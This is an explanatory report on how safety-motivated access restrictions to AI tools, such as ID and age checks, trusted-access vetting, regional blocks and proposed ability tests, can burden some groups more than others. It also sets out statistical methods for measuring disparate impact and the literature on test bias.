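# Disparate impact of safety-motivated access restrictions on AI tools

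## The restrictions now in use and what disparate impact means

An access restriction is a rule or check that a person must satisfy before using an AI tool or one of its capabilities. A company may require a passport, estimate a user's age, or block a whole country. AI companies write most of these rules and governments now write some, usually for safety. But a check can also exclude people its designers did not have in mind, such as those with no passport or no employer to vouch for them, and these people are more common in some groups than in others. When a rule is neutral on its face but burdens one group much more than another, US lawyers say it has a disparate impact. The term in British and EU law is indirect discrimination.

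### Three aims

Some restrictions are meant to stop people from using AI to harm others. A model that can find security holes in software is useful both to people who maintain the software and to people who want to break into it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk therefore depends on the user as well as the model, and OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, checks users' identities before giving them access to its stronger security tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this as a shift from limiting what models do to verifying who can use them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, restricted access much more tightly at the time, giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations.

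Other restrictions protect the user. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, forbids companies to offer minors chatbots that pretend to be human, claim a personal relationship with the user or encourage self-harm. Such a rule restricts the same people it is meant to protect, so an adult mistaken for a minor is restricted without any benefit.

The remaining aim is national security. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies excluding Chinese-controlled companies on the ground that their governments can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. This reasoning does not depend on what a particular customer has done or intends to do. Governments also use this reasoning. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every foreign national. Bloomberg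 Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying. The order lasted until 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

A single check often serves several aims. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks users for identity documents to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law. When OpenAI began to require organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested possible motives ranging from blocking hostile developers to protecting OpenAI's own intellectual property. These were an outside research firm's guesses, but they are a reason to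 ask how much of any "safety" restriction is about safety, because a burden that might be worth bearing to prevent an attack is harder to defend as protection for a trade secret.

### Four kinds of check

The restrictions themselves come in four kinds.

- **Tests of ability** would make users show knowledge or reasoning before they get in. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have every user of advanced AI study for and pass an online exam, at a cost of some 5 to 12 hours.
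- **Identity and age checks** establish who a user is, or how old. Claude sometimes demands a government photo ID and a live selfie, while ChatGPT estimates age from how a person uses the account.
- **KYC-style vetting** takes its name from "know your customer", the duty of banks to identify their customers, assess their risk and monitor them. OpenAI's Daybreak, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, is a trusted-access programme, meaning that it gives vetted users capabilities withheld from everyone else.
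- **Regional blocks** refuse service by location, nationality or ownership. Anthropic bars any company that is more than 50% owned by companies in places it does not serve, such as China, even if the company operates elsewhere.

Regional blocks have the widest reach, since a single line in the terms of service can exclude a whole country. They are not unique to Anthropic. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China.

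Identity checks are so far patchy. Anthropic says they apply to "a few use cases", and when it changed its privacy policy in the summer of 2026 to allow for document scans and facial templates, a spokesperson told reporters that the change concerned a small subset of flagged accounts (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). Age checks are spreading faster because legislators have taken them up. By July 2026, 12 US states had some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. These laws do not always require an age check, but New York's does, and it lets companies accept a user's declaration that they are a minor but not that they are an adult. Vetting covers fewer people than either identity or age checks. In April 2026, OpenAI said it planned to admit thousands of individuals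 and hundreds of teams.

Tests of ability have been proposed, but no major AI provider is known to make its users pass a cognitive test or any other exam. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose pages on identity, age and vetted access list no such requirement, and weaker for Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. The closest current practice is probably Daybreak's application process, in which OpenAI may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and considers whether the applicant can strengthen the wider security community. A reviewer judges professional standing case by case, without an exam, but this could still favour people who already have a reputation.

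### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

Suppose an AI company requires a passport from every new user, and that 90% of people in one ethnic group have one but only 50% in another. The rule doesn't mention race, sex or religion. If everyone applies and the check makes no mistakes, the pass rates are 90% and 50%, and the refusal rates are 10% and 50%. Members of the second group are therefore five times as likely to be refused. This difference is called disparate impact, and it arises even if nobody at the company considered ethnicity.

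If the company asks for a passport only when a user's name looks Arab, that is disparate treatment, because the rule sorts people by a protected trait (a characteristic, such as race, covered by discrimination law). A neutrally worded rule is also disparate treatment if the company chose it to keep a group out.

The distinction matters for safety measures in particular because they usually have a good motive. A good motive is a defense against the charge of intending to exclude a group, but it doesn't change the gap between the 90 and the 50. Still, a disparate impact is not in itself wrong. It raises the question of whether the rule is justified, and the company may be able to show that it is. The passport rule might prevent serious harm, and there might be no less discriminatory alternative, meaning a rule that serves the same aim about as well and excludes fewer people from the burdened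 group.

Not all AI restrictions are neutral. An age limit explicitly sorts people by age, and the June 2026 order sorted them by nationality. Whether this is unlawful treatment depends on which traits the relevant law protects, and in which settings.

### Four ways to end up outside

A refusal rate lumps together people whose situations have little in common.

Some people are ineligible by rule. A sixteen-year-old may not use Claude, because Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* limits the service to adults. A freelance security researcher cannot apply for Daybreak Red, the programme's upper tier, because OpenAI opens it only to approved organisations, though a few individuals have access as exceptions. In these cases the check works as its designers intended, so anyone who objects has to object to the rule rather than the check.

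Others qualify but cannot supply the evidence. Claude's identity check accepts only a physical, undamaged, unexpired government photo ID. It rejects photocopies, student cards, temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences on phones. The user also needs a phone with a camera. A forty-year-old whose licence expired last month is no more dangerous than before, but she cannot prove her identity until she renews it or finds another accepted document. New York's law makes some allowance for people like her. Until the state attorney general's rules take effect, a company must offer more than one way to show age, and at least one must either not require government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company.

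Other people are wrongly refused because the check makes a mistake. ChatGPT's age prediction uses signals such as the topics a person discusses and when they are online, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that it "is not perfect". An adult who asks for help with school algebra late in the afternoon might be mistaken for a fourteen-year-old. This is the plainest kind of false refusal, which means keeping out someone the restriction's designers did not mean to stop. It is also the easiest kind to correct on appeal, because the evidence exists and was only misread.

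Finally, deterrence occurs when people never attempt the check because of its cost, its difficulty or the risk they see in it. Anthropic promises not to train its models on identity data or pass the data on for marketing, but says it will disclose the data where valid legal process requires. Most users will find that unremarkable, but it may deter someone who fears the immigration authorities or lives under a government that jails its critics. SC Media reports that users have also criticised Persona, the company that runs the check, over how long it keeps data and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel. Such complaints show why people might avoid the check, but not how many do.

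Distinguishing the four is useful because each leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy. A failed scan appears in the company's records, but a person who gave up after reading the list of acceptable documents may not appear in any. Better document-reading software helps people whose documents were misread, but not those who have no document to scan.

### What losing access costs

Access restrictions matter because AI tools now do some of the work that skilled people are paid for. Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that looks for flaws in code and proposes repairs, had by April 2026 contributed to fixing more than 3,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, which is specialists' work. OpenAI (2026) cites a study by the European Investment Bank that put AI's contribution to European labour productivity at around 4%. OpenAI has an interest in a high figure, and an average over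 a continent is a poor guide to how much exclusion harms one person. Exclusion does not affect someone who never opens a chatbot, but a programmer whose competitors hand whole jobs to AI agents may lose contracts because of it.

That second case shows that the loss is partly relative, which the average hides. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents differ from earlier technology because they act as delegates, pursuing goals on a person's behalf and competing directly with other people's agents. If that is right, a tenant without an agent is worse off in a dispute once the landlord has one, even though the tenant's own tools have not changed. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but the paper usefully distinguishes three ways people can be unequal here: in the availability, quality and quantity of the agents they can use.

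People who are denied an account know they lack access, but a missing capability is much easier to overlook. The first is a failure of availability and the second a failure of quality. The freelance security researcher, for example, has a paid account and can apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, which makes some models less likely to refuse security questions. But Blue changes nothing for GPT-6.2 Astra, where only Red brings fewer refusals. If she and a researcher at an approved company ask that model the same question, it may answer him and refuse her. A count of accounts would show them as equals, and she may not even realise that a different status would have got her an answer.

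OpenAI and Anthropic restrict young people's access to different degrees. When OpenAI's system predicts that a user is under 18, the account stays active with limits on sensitive content and some features. When Anthropic detects signs of a minor, it disables the account until the user passes an age check. An adult misjudged by both systems therefore loses some features at OpenAI but all access at Anthropic until they pass the check. Actual minors can't pass it, so for them the difference lasts. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* maintains that teenagers should have AI at home, at school and as they prepare for work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view, and Anthropic might answer that a sixteen-year-old is safer without the product. But the harm of a refusal depends on what the user loses, so an assessment has to record that as well as the number of people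 refused.

### Whose exclusion is in question

The groups that matter here are those that already have less money, less schooling or less secure legal status, or that have a history of being discriminated against. Which of them a restriction burdens depends on what it requires. An engineer in Shanghai with a valid passport would pass an identity check but is shut out by a regional block. A pensioner in Ohio who has stopped driving and never travelled abroad lives in a permitted region but may have no valid photo ID. The table below is based on what each check requires and is only a starting point for identifying who is affected.

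| Restriction | What a person needs | Groups to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Test of ability | Schooling, fluency in the language of the test, a format that suits them | Disabled people, people with little schooling, second-language speakers |
| Identity check | A current photo ID and a phone with a camera | Poor, homeless and elderly people, migrants |
| Face check or age estimate | A face, or habits of use, that the software reads correctly | Any group on which the software makes more errors, for instance by skin colour or disability |
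| KYC-style vetting | An employer or a record that reviewers recognise | Independent workers, small organisations, people outside rich countries |
| Regional block | The right location, nationality or owners | Foreign nationals, emigrants, ethnic groups with ties to a blocked country |

The first step in an assessment is to compare how the restriction affects different groups, because without that comparison a disparity is only suspected. The second is to identify which of the check's requirements causes the gap and whether that requirement improves safety. Those findings make it possible to consider whether discrimination law applies. A lawful restriction can still burden people too much for the protection it provides, so the next step is to weigh that protection against the burden and consider who bears it. The last step is to look for a version of the restriction that keeps the protection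 and excludes fewer people.

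## How to measure whether a restriction shuts out one group more than another

To compare how a restriction affects different groups, an assessor has to specify the rule, the groups, and the pool of people to count, then record where each person passed or failed. The arithmetic is short. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whom to count and finding out which group each person belongs to.

### The rule, the groups and the pool

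The rule should be specific enough that a person either meets it or doesn't. For example, "the user must photograph an unexpired government ID and take a live selfie" can be measured, but "Anthropic verifies identity" is too vague. If a company offers several ways to get access, the measurement should cover them together, because a person who fails one may pass another. *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), official US guidance on hiring from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and four other federal bodies, likewise counts the combined results of all routes to a job.

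It is best to choose the groups before seeing any results, by asking who is likely to lack what the check requires. An assessor who compares twenty groups afterwards will probably find one that does badly by chance. The benchmark is the group with the highest pass rate, even if it is not the majority. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticise computer scientists for fixing the majority as the benchmark in fairness software, because the comparison is then wrong whenever a minority has the highest pass rate.

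Choosing the comparison pool is harder. Watkins and her co-authors point out that an analyst studying women firefighters in Brooklyn could compare their numbers with the women of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and that some discrimination claims have failed because the pool was too broad. For an AI security tool, a pool of all adults would be too broad, since most of them would never want it. A pool of people who uploaded a document would be too narrow, since anyone without one has already dropped out. Everyone who would have wanted access is the pool that best reflects the restriction's effect, but a company usually has data only on those who attempted the check. An assessment should report results for both pools if it can.

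### From stages to rates

In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 people in group A and 10,000 in group B want access to an AI tool. Each person needs an accepted document and must then get through a capture step, in which software reads photographs of the document and the person's face.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Want access | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hold an accepted document | 9,700 (97%) | 8,500 (85%) |
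| Also get through capture | 9,506 (98% of holders) | 8,075 (95% of holders) |
| Pass rate | 95.1% | 80.8% |
| Refusal rate | 4.9% | 19.3% |

Two ratios summarise the difference:

- pass-rate ratio = pass rate of B ÷ pass rate of A = 80.8 ÷ 95.1 = 0.85
- refusal-rate ratio = refusal rate of B ÷ refusal rate of A = 19.3 ÷ 4.9 = 3.9

So B's members pass 85% as often as A's, and the check refuses them 3.9 times as often. Both statements describe the same check.

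Splitting the check into stages shows where the gap arises. The check shuts out 1,431 more people from B than from A, and missing documents account for 1,200 of that difference. Perfect capture software would therefore remove only a small part of the gap. It would reduce refusals in both groups, to 15% in B and 3% in A, but raise the ratio between the refusal rates from 3.9 to 5. An assessment should therefore give the difference in percentage points alongside the ratios.

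A disparity can also arise before the check begins. Anthropic asks only some users for identity documents, and it may ask one group more often than another. If it asked 2% of A and 6% of B, and both then passed at the rates above, it would refuse about 0.1% of A's users and 1.2% of B's, nearly twelve times the share. The pass-rate ratio across all users would be 0.99.

For hiring, US agencies look first at the whole process and normally examine its parts only if the total shows a disparity. This approach is poorly suited to AI tools. A generous appeals process might equalize the totals by readmitting everyone in group B whom the software misread, but only after they had waited three weeks for access that members of group A got in a minute.

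### Why the four-fifths rule misses this gap

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The codified text, EEOC (2024), generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. In one official example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the white rate gives 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian figure indicates adverse impact.

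The document check above has a ratio of 0.85 and satisfies the rule because the rule compares pass rates, which cannot differ much in proportion when nearly everyone passes. If the highest group passes at a rate p, another group's rate can drop to 0.8p without breaking the rule. Its members are then refused (1 − 0.8p) ÷ (1 − p) times as often as members of the top group, and that ratio grows quickly as p approaches 100%.

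| Highest group's pass rate | Lowest pass rate the rule accepts | Refusal rates | Refusal-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 50% and 60% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 64% | 20% and 36% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 76% | 5% and 24% | 4.8 |
| 99% | 79.2% | 1% and 20.8% | 20.8 |

Hiring often falls in the upper rows because many applicants are rejected. An identity or age check that most users are expected to pass falls in the lower rows, where the rule is poor at detecting disparities.

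The EEOC and its partner agencies addressed this problem in their 1979 guidance, using the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record. The rule would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but the agencies would find adverse impact because Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the figures come from a large national sample. Watkins and her co-authors note that, in general, swapping "yes" for "no" in the formula produces a different number. An assessor's choice to use only one of the two ratios therefore affects how serious the disparity looks.

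The refusal-rate ratio can mislead in the opposite direction. If a check refuses 1 person in 10,000 from one group and 5 in 10,000 from another, the ratio is 5, but only four more people in every 10,000 lose access. Those four may still have a strong complaint, but it is about their own treatment rather than the exclusion of a group.

The rule's official standing is also weakening. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The federal personnel office then dropped its references to them, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC has sent a plan to rescind them to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. This changes little for AI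 access, because the guidelines cover employment decisions, not whom a software company accepts as a customer. The ratio remains a useful calculation whatever happens to the guidelines, and lenders use it too, as *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes.

### Chance and small groups

Before anyone explains a gap, they should ask whether luck could have produced it. The usual test for two proportions divides the difference in pass rates by the amount of variation that chance alone would create:

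z = (pA − pB) ÷ √[ p(1 − p) × (1/nA + 1/nB) ]

Here pA and pB are the two groups' pass rates, nA and nB are the numbers of people in each group, and p is the pass rate of both groups combined. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 means a gap this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the check treated both groups alike. If 951 of 1,000 people pass in one group and 808 of 1,000 in the other, z is about 9.8, which for practical purposes rules out chance. If 19 of 20 pass in one group and 16 of 20 in the other, the rates are almost the same, but z is only 1.4. Fisher's exact test is more reliable with so few people because it counts the possible outcomes directly. The test gives a probability of about 34% for a gap at least this large.

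According to Watkins and colleagues, US courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. The agencies preferred the simpler rule because a large real difference often fails a significance test when the sample is small. But small samples also make the four-fifths rule unreliable. In another official example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies would not act on such figures alone, but they would if the lower rate persisted long enough to form a pattern. A company with few users from some group can likewise combine several months of results, provided the check has not changed in that time.

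Very large samples create the opposite problem. With a million people in each group, pass rates of 95.1% and 95.0% give a z above 3, although hardly anyone would call that a serious disparity. Under the guidelines, a difference too small to violate the four-fifths rule must therefore be judged on its practical as well as its statistical significance. AI companies with hundreds of millions of users will find statistically significant gaps in nearly every comparison, so the size of the gap is more informative for them.

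### Pass rates, false refusals and predictive value

So far every refusal has counted the same, but some refusals are intended. An age check, for example, is supposed to keep minors out. Once intended refusals are distinguished from the rest, "treating two groups equally" can mean at least three things.

- **Equal pass rates**: the check admits the same share of each group.
- **Equal false-refusal rates**: among the people it ought to admit, the check refuses the same share of each group.
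- **Equal predictive value**: among the people it refuses, the same share in each group really are people it was meant to stop.

These conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group that the check is meant to stop. For example, 100 users from group A might include 10 minors and 90 adults, while 100 from group B, a younger community, include 50 of each. The table shows three age checks, each achieving one kind of equality.

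| What the check equalises | Users refused (A, B) | Adults wrongly refused (A, B) | Minors as a share of those refused (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-refusal rates | 18, 50 | 9 of 90 (10%), 5 of 50 (10%) | 50%, 90% |
| Predictive value | 12, 60 | 3 of 90 (3%), 15 of 50 (30%) | 75%, 75% |
| Pass rates | 30, 30 | 20 of 90 (22%), none of 50 | 33%, 100% |

The first two checks catch 90% of the minors in each group. When false-refusal rates are equal, a refusal is strong evidence that someone in B is a minor, but a refused person in A is no more likely to be a minor than an adult. When predictive value is equal, a refused person is equally likely to be a minor in either group, but an adult in B is nine times as likely as an adult in A to be wrongly refused. The check with equal pass rates has to refuse 20 adults in A to equalize the rates, and it lets in 20 minors in B.

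Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects these quantities. In the terms used here, it is:

false-refusal rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × c

where b is the base rate, v the predictive value and c the share of minors caught. If v and c are the same for both groups and b differs, the false-refusal rates have to differ. Putting in 75% for v and 90% for c gives 3.3% for A and 30% for B, as in the table.

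Chouldechova was trying to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The tool's defenders and critics both had their numbers right, but they were measuring different kinds of equality. Defenders pointed out that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Critics pointed out that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of the Black ones and 23% of the white ones as high-risk.

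A better algorithm would remove the conflict only if it were perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* for systems that give each person a probability. Suppose the age check gives each user a probability of being a minor, and that its scores are calibrated, meaning that in each group, 30% of the users with a score of 30% are minors. The scores in each group must then add up to the number of minors in it. Suppose also that adults have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that minors have the same average score, y. For A this gives 90x + 10y = 10, and for B it gives 50x + 50y = 50. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the check never makes a mistake. If the two groups had equal shares of minors, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. The paper also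 proves that when base rates differ, equal average scores across whole groups conflict with calibration and with having the same x and y in both groups.

So someone has to choose, and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes this as a difficult decision for the people affected. For access restrictions, the choice is often easier than in criminal justice. Where the aim is to stop misuse, the people to be stopped are probably very rare. If they are 1 in 1,000 users in group A and 2 in 1,000 in group B, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly refuses 10% of everyone else passes 89.9% of A and 89.8% of B. Equal false-refusal rates and equal pass rates are then almost the same thing. Predictive value still differs by a factor of two, but it is below 2% in both groups, and nearly everyone refused is harmless. The overall refusal rate is therefore a fair stand-in for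 the false-refusal rate, which is useful because a company rarely learns what the people it turned away would have done.

Age checks are different because many users are minors, the share of minors may vary between communities, and a company can find out the true ages of a test sample. For these checks, the figures to compare between groups are the false-refusal rate among adults and the share of minors the check misses.

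### People who never appear in the data

In the document example, if people without an accepted document read the requirements and leave, the company records only 9,700 attempts from A and 8,500 from B, with pass rates of 98% and 95%. The refusal-rate ratio falls from 3.9 to 2.5, and the 1,500 people in B who had no accepted document are missing from the data. The harder a requirement is to meet, the more of its effect can be missing from such records.

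The hiring guidance has the same weakness, because a person who voluntarily withdraws at any stage no longer counts as an applicant when an employer computes the rates. The agencies partly made up for this by saying that standards that disproportionately discourage one group may still need justification, and that employers should keep records on people who applied and later withdrew. Under the guidelines, the EEOC may also infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no data and employs fewer people from a group than expected given the local labour market.

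An AI company could similarly count how many users see the request for ID, how many start and how many finish, which at least gives the size of the loss. It can also compare the make-up of its users before and after the requirement begins, ideally alongside a country where nothing changed, to avoid mistaking a seasonal dip for an effect of the check. Surveying people who don't use the tool can reach those who never opened an account, and is the only one of these methods that lets the company learn why they didn't.

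### Measuring without demographic records

Comparing the effects on different groups requires knowing who belongs to each one, and often nobody does. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except for mortgages. This ban is meant to prevent discrimination, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect. An AI company may have only a user's email address and payment card details, and asking about race or disability could itself deter users.

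Analysts in lending and health care often infer race from names and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, BISG multiplies how common the surname is within that group by the group's share of the local population, using census tables for both figures. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives the example of a person named Diaz in ZIP code 90403, who comes out as 81% likely to be Hispanic and 13% likely to be white. The analyst can either put Diaz in the most likely group or count 0.81 of a person as Hispanic and 0.13 as white.

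Disparities calculated from these guesses may be inaccurate even though the individual guesses are fairly good. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on North Carolina's voter file, where people state their own race. The true gap between Black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG estimate was 24.1. BISG assigns the same racial probabilities to everyone with the same surname and area. If a check refuses the Black users among them more often than the white users, BISG counts some of the Black users' refusals toward the white group and underestimates the gap.

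In the document example, if 10% of the people labelled A really belong to B, and 20% of those labelled B really belong to A, the measured refusal rates become 6.4% for A and 16.4% for B, instead of 4.9% and 19.3%. The ratio between them drops from 3.9 to 2.6, even if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to who passes.

When mistakes in inferred race are related to the outcome, they can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, linked North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes and found that using inferred race sometimes shrank and sometimes inflated the measured disparity. A small disparity estimated with BISG is therefore weak evidence that a restriction is fair, and a large one doesn't prove that it is unfair.

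There are better ways to use the same information. One is to report the full range of disparities consistent with the data instead of a single number. Another is the correction that McCartan and colleagues propose, which raised the North Carolina estimate to 48.5 points. It assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surnames are unrelated to the outcome. That may hold for a rule about passports, but it fails for a check that compares names with a sanctions list, or for software that mishandles long or accented names.

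BISG is also poorly suited to AI tools. It needs a surname and a US address, and the census surname files omit many minority surnames because they are uncommon (*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, 2024). It cannot identify disabled people or undocumented migrants, or be applied to people who left before giving their name.

For most AI restrictions, a test panel would probably be more useful. The company or an outside body recruits volunteers, including people without documents, and asks them to state their own group and attempt the check. This avoids guessing anyone's race and shows part of the check's deterrent effect, though volunteers may be more patient and trusting than ordinary users. Where group membership can only be inferred, *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) sensibly argues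 that such estimates can be valid for measuring groups but not for classifying individuals.

### Combined traits

Comparing refusal rates by sex and by skin tone separately can hide a larger disparity for people with a particular combination of the two. Suppose a face check refuses 5% of lighter-skinned men, 3% of lighter-skinned women, 3% of darker-skinned men and 9% of darker-skinned women, with equal numbers in each group. It then refuses 4% of men and 6% of women, and 4% of lighter-skinned and 6% of darker-skinned people, a ratio of 1.5 in each comparison. But it refuses darker-skinned women three times as often as darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned women.

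The 1979 guidance did not require employers to check for adverse impact on subgroups defined by both race and sex, because the agencies thought a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. They made that assumption about hiring tests, and there is little reason to extend it to face recognition, where some systems have had their highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Chouldechova found a related problem in the COMPAS data. Balancing error rates between two groups overall does not guarantee balance within finer categories, such as defendants with the same number of earlier offences.

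But every added trait makes the groups smaller. Two sexes, six racial categories and four age bands produce 48 groups, so a panel of 1,000 people would have about 20 in each, too few to detect the gap between 95% and 80% reliably. It makes more sense to pick a few combinations that there is a technical reason to worry about and recruit several hundred people for each. Groups that are small to begin with also need to be recruited in these numbers. The hiring guidance generally requires no calculation for groups below 2% of the workforce. Applied to a face check, that rule would remove the need to test it on people with facial disfigurements, who are among those it is most likely to misread.

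## How to judge a cognitive test as a condition of access

No major AI provider makes people pass an exam before using its models, so the evidence on tests of ability comes from schools, employers, clinics and polling places. Much of it concerns claims that a test is biased, and the same test can be biased in one sense but not in another.

Warne, Yoon and Price (2014), in *Exploring the Various Interpretations of "Test Bias"*, list five senses of the term. One of them, unequal consequences for different groups, is the same as disparate impact, and they argue that it is not a form of bias. A test can therefore be unbiased in every technical sense and still shut out one group far more than another. The other four senses concern what scores mean and help to show where a gap between groups comes from.

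### Four meanings of "test bias"

The most popular meaning of "test bias" is a difference in groups' average scores, which researchers express in standard deviations (one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale). Warne and his co-authors report that testing experts unanimously reject this meaning, and they use a thought experiment to explain why. If medical interns working 80 hours a week scored lower than tenured professors on a test of job satisfaction, nobody would blame the test. The example shows that a score gap can reflect a real difference between groups, but it doesn't establish that any particular gap does.

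A question is biased if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. The neutral term is differential item functioning. As Zumbo explains, test developers look for it when, for example, they adapt a test to a new language or population. The usual method is to sort people by total score and compare the groups within each score band. Suppose a 20-question AI safety exam includes a question containing the phrase "a rule of thumb". Among people who scored 15, 80% of native English speakers answered that question correctly, but only 55% of second-language speakers did. The question probably measures knowledge of idiom as well as safety. But because this method uses the total score to measure ability, it cannot detect a handicap that affects all 20 questions equally.

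Measurement invariance applies the same idea to the whole test. It holds when people of a given ability have the same spread of scores whatever their group:

F(X | T, V) = F(X | T)

Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they give several subtests and assume that each score follows an equation such as X = τ + λT + e. X is the score, T is ability, λ is how strongly ability raises the score, τ is a starting level and e is random error. Researchers first let each group have its own λ and τ, then force the values to be equal across groups and check whether the equation fits clearly worse. If τ has to differ between groups, members of one group score lower on that subtest than equally able members of the other.

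Differential prediction concerns something outside the test, such as college grades or performance at work. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, set out the standard model, which goes back to the psychologist Anne Cleary in 1968:

Y = β0 + β1X + β2M + β3XM + e

Y is the outcome, X is the score, and M is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. If β2 and β3 are both zero, one line predicts the outcome equally well for everyone. If only β2 differs from zero, the groups have parallel lines, and people in one group do better than people with the same score in the other. If β3 differs from zero, the lines have different slopes, so an extra point on the test predicts a larger change in the outcome for one group.

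### Schooling, language and familiarity

Greenfield (1997), in *You Can't Take It With You*, argues that even puzzles that need no particular knowledge rest on conventions that people largely learn at school. In Liberia, researchers asked Kpelle participants to sort 20 objects, expecting them to put foods with foods and tools with tools. The participants paired a knife with a potato, because the knife cuts the potato, and often explained that a wise man would do it that way. When the researchers asked how a fool would do it, the participants sorted the objects into the four categories the researchers had expected.

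The format of a question can cause as much trouble as its content. Greenfield and a colleague found that Zinacantecan Maya in Mexico with little or no schooling could continue a striped pattern very competently with coloured sticks. When the researchers offered the patterns as multiple choice on paper, participants stacked the papers or tried to build something out of them. Apparently, it made no sense to them that someone would offer three options when two were useless. Greenfield also cites results from Africa and Madagascar, where scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a multiple-choice puzzle test that its developers intended to be culture-free, rose in proportion to years of schooling.

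Other researchers emphasise what tests have in common across cultures. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, looked for a general factor, *g*, which is what mental tests share when people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. They gathered 97 samples covering 52,340 people in 31 countries. A single factor emerged clearly in 71 samples, and in 23 of the other 26, several factors emerged that themselves reduced to one. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports the same pattern among 217 Ecuadorian adults, whose scores on 11 tests all correlated positively.

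This contradicts Greenfield less than it seems to. If schooling improves performance on every mental test, scores will correlate wherever some people have had more schooling than others. A shared pattern of correlations does not show that a score of 90 means the same thing in two countries. Warne and Burningham agree. In notes posted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), Warne quotes their warning that comparing levels of ability requires measurement invariance. Scores on the Wechsler intelligence tests from Ghana and Kenya meet that condition when compared with American norms, but scores from Pakistan and Sudan do not. Greenfield predicts that highly educated people in different countries will share most of the conventions. Both sides could therefore accept that a test might work well for graduates in Lagos and Los Angeles, and badly for someone in either city who left school at ten.

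Invariance is a disputed standard. *The Mismeasure of Culture* argues that it is rarely the right condition for comparing cultures, and that a scale's relations with other variables can make group differences meaningful without it. That may be true in research on attitudes, the source of the paper's example, but a company that refuses people because of their scores has more need for equal scores to mean the same thing. The best evidence in defense of ability tests comes from well-built tests taken by people who grew up in the country where the test was made, but an AI company's customers live all over the world.

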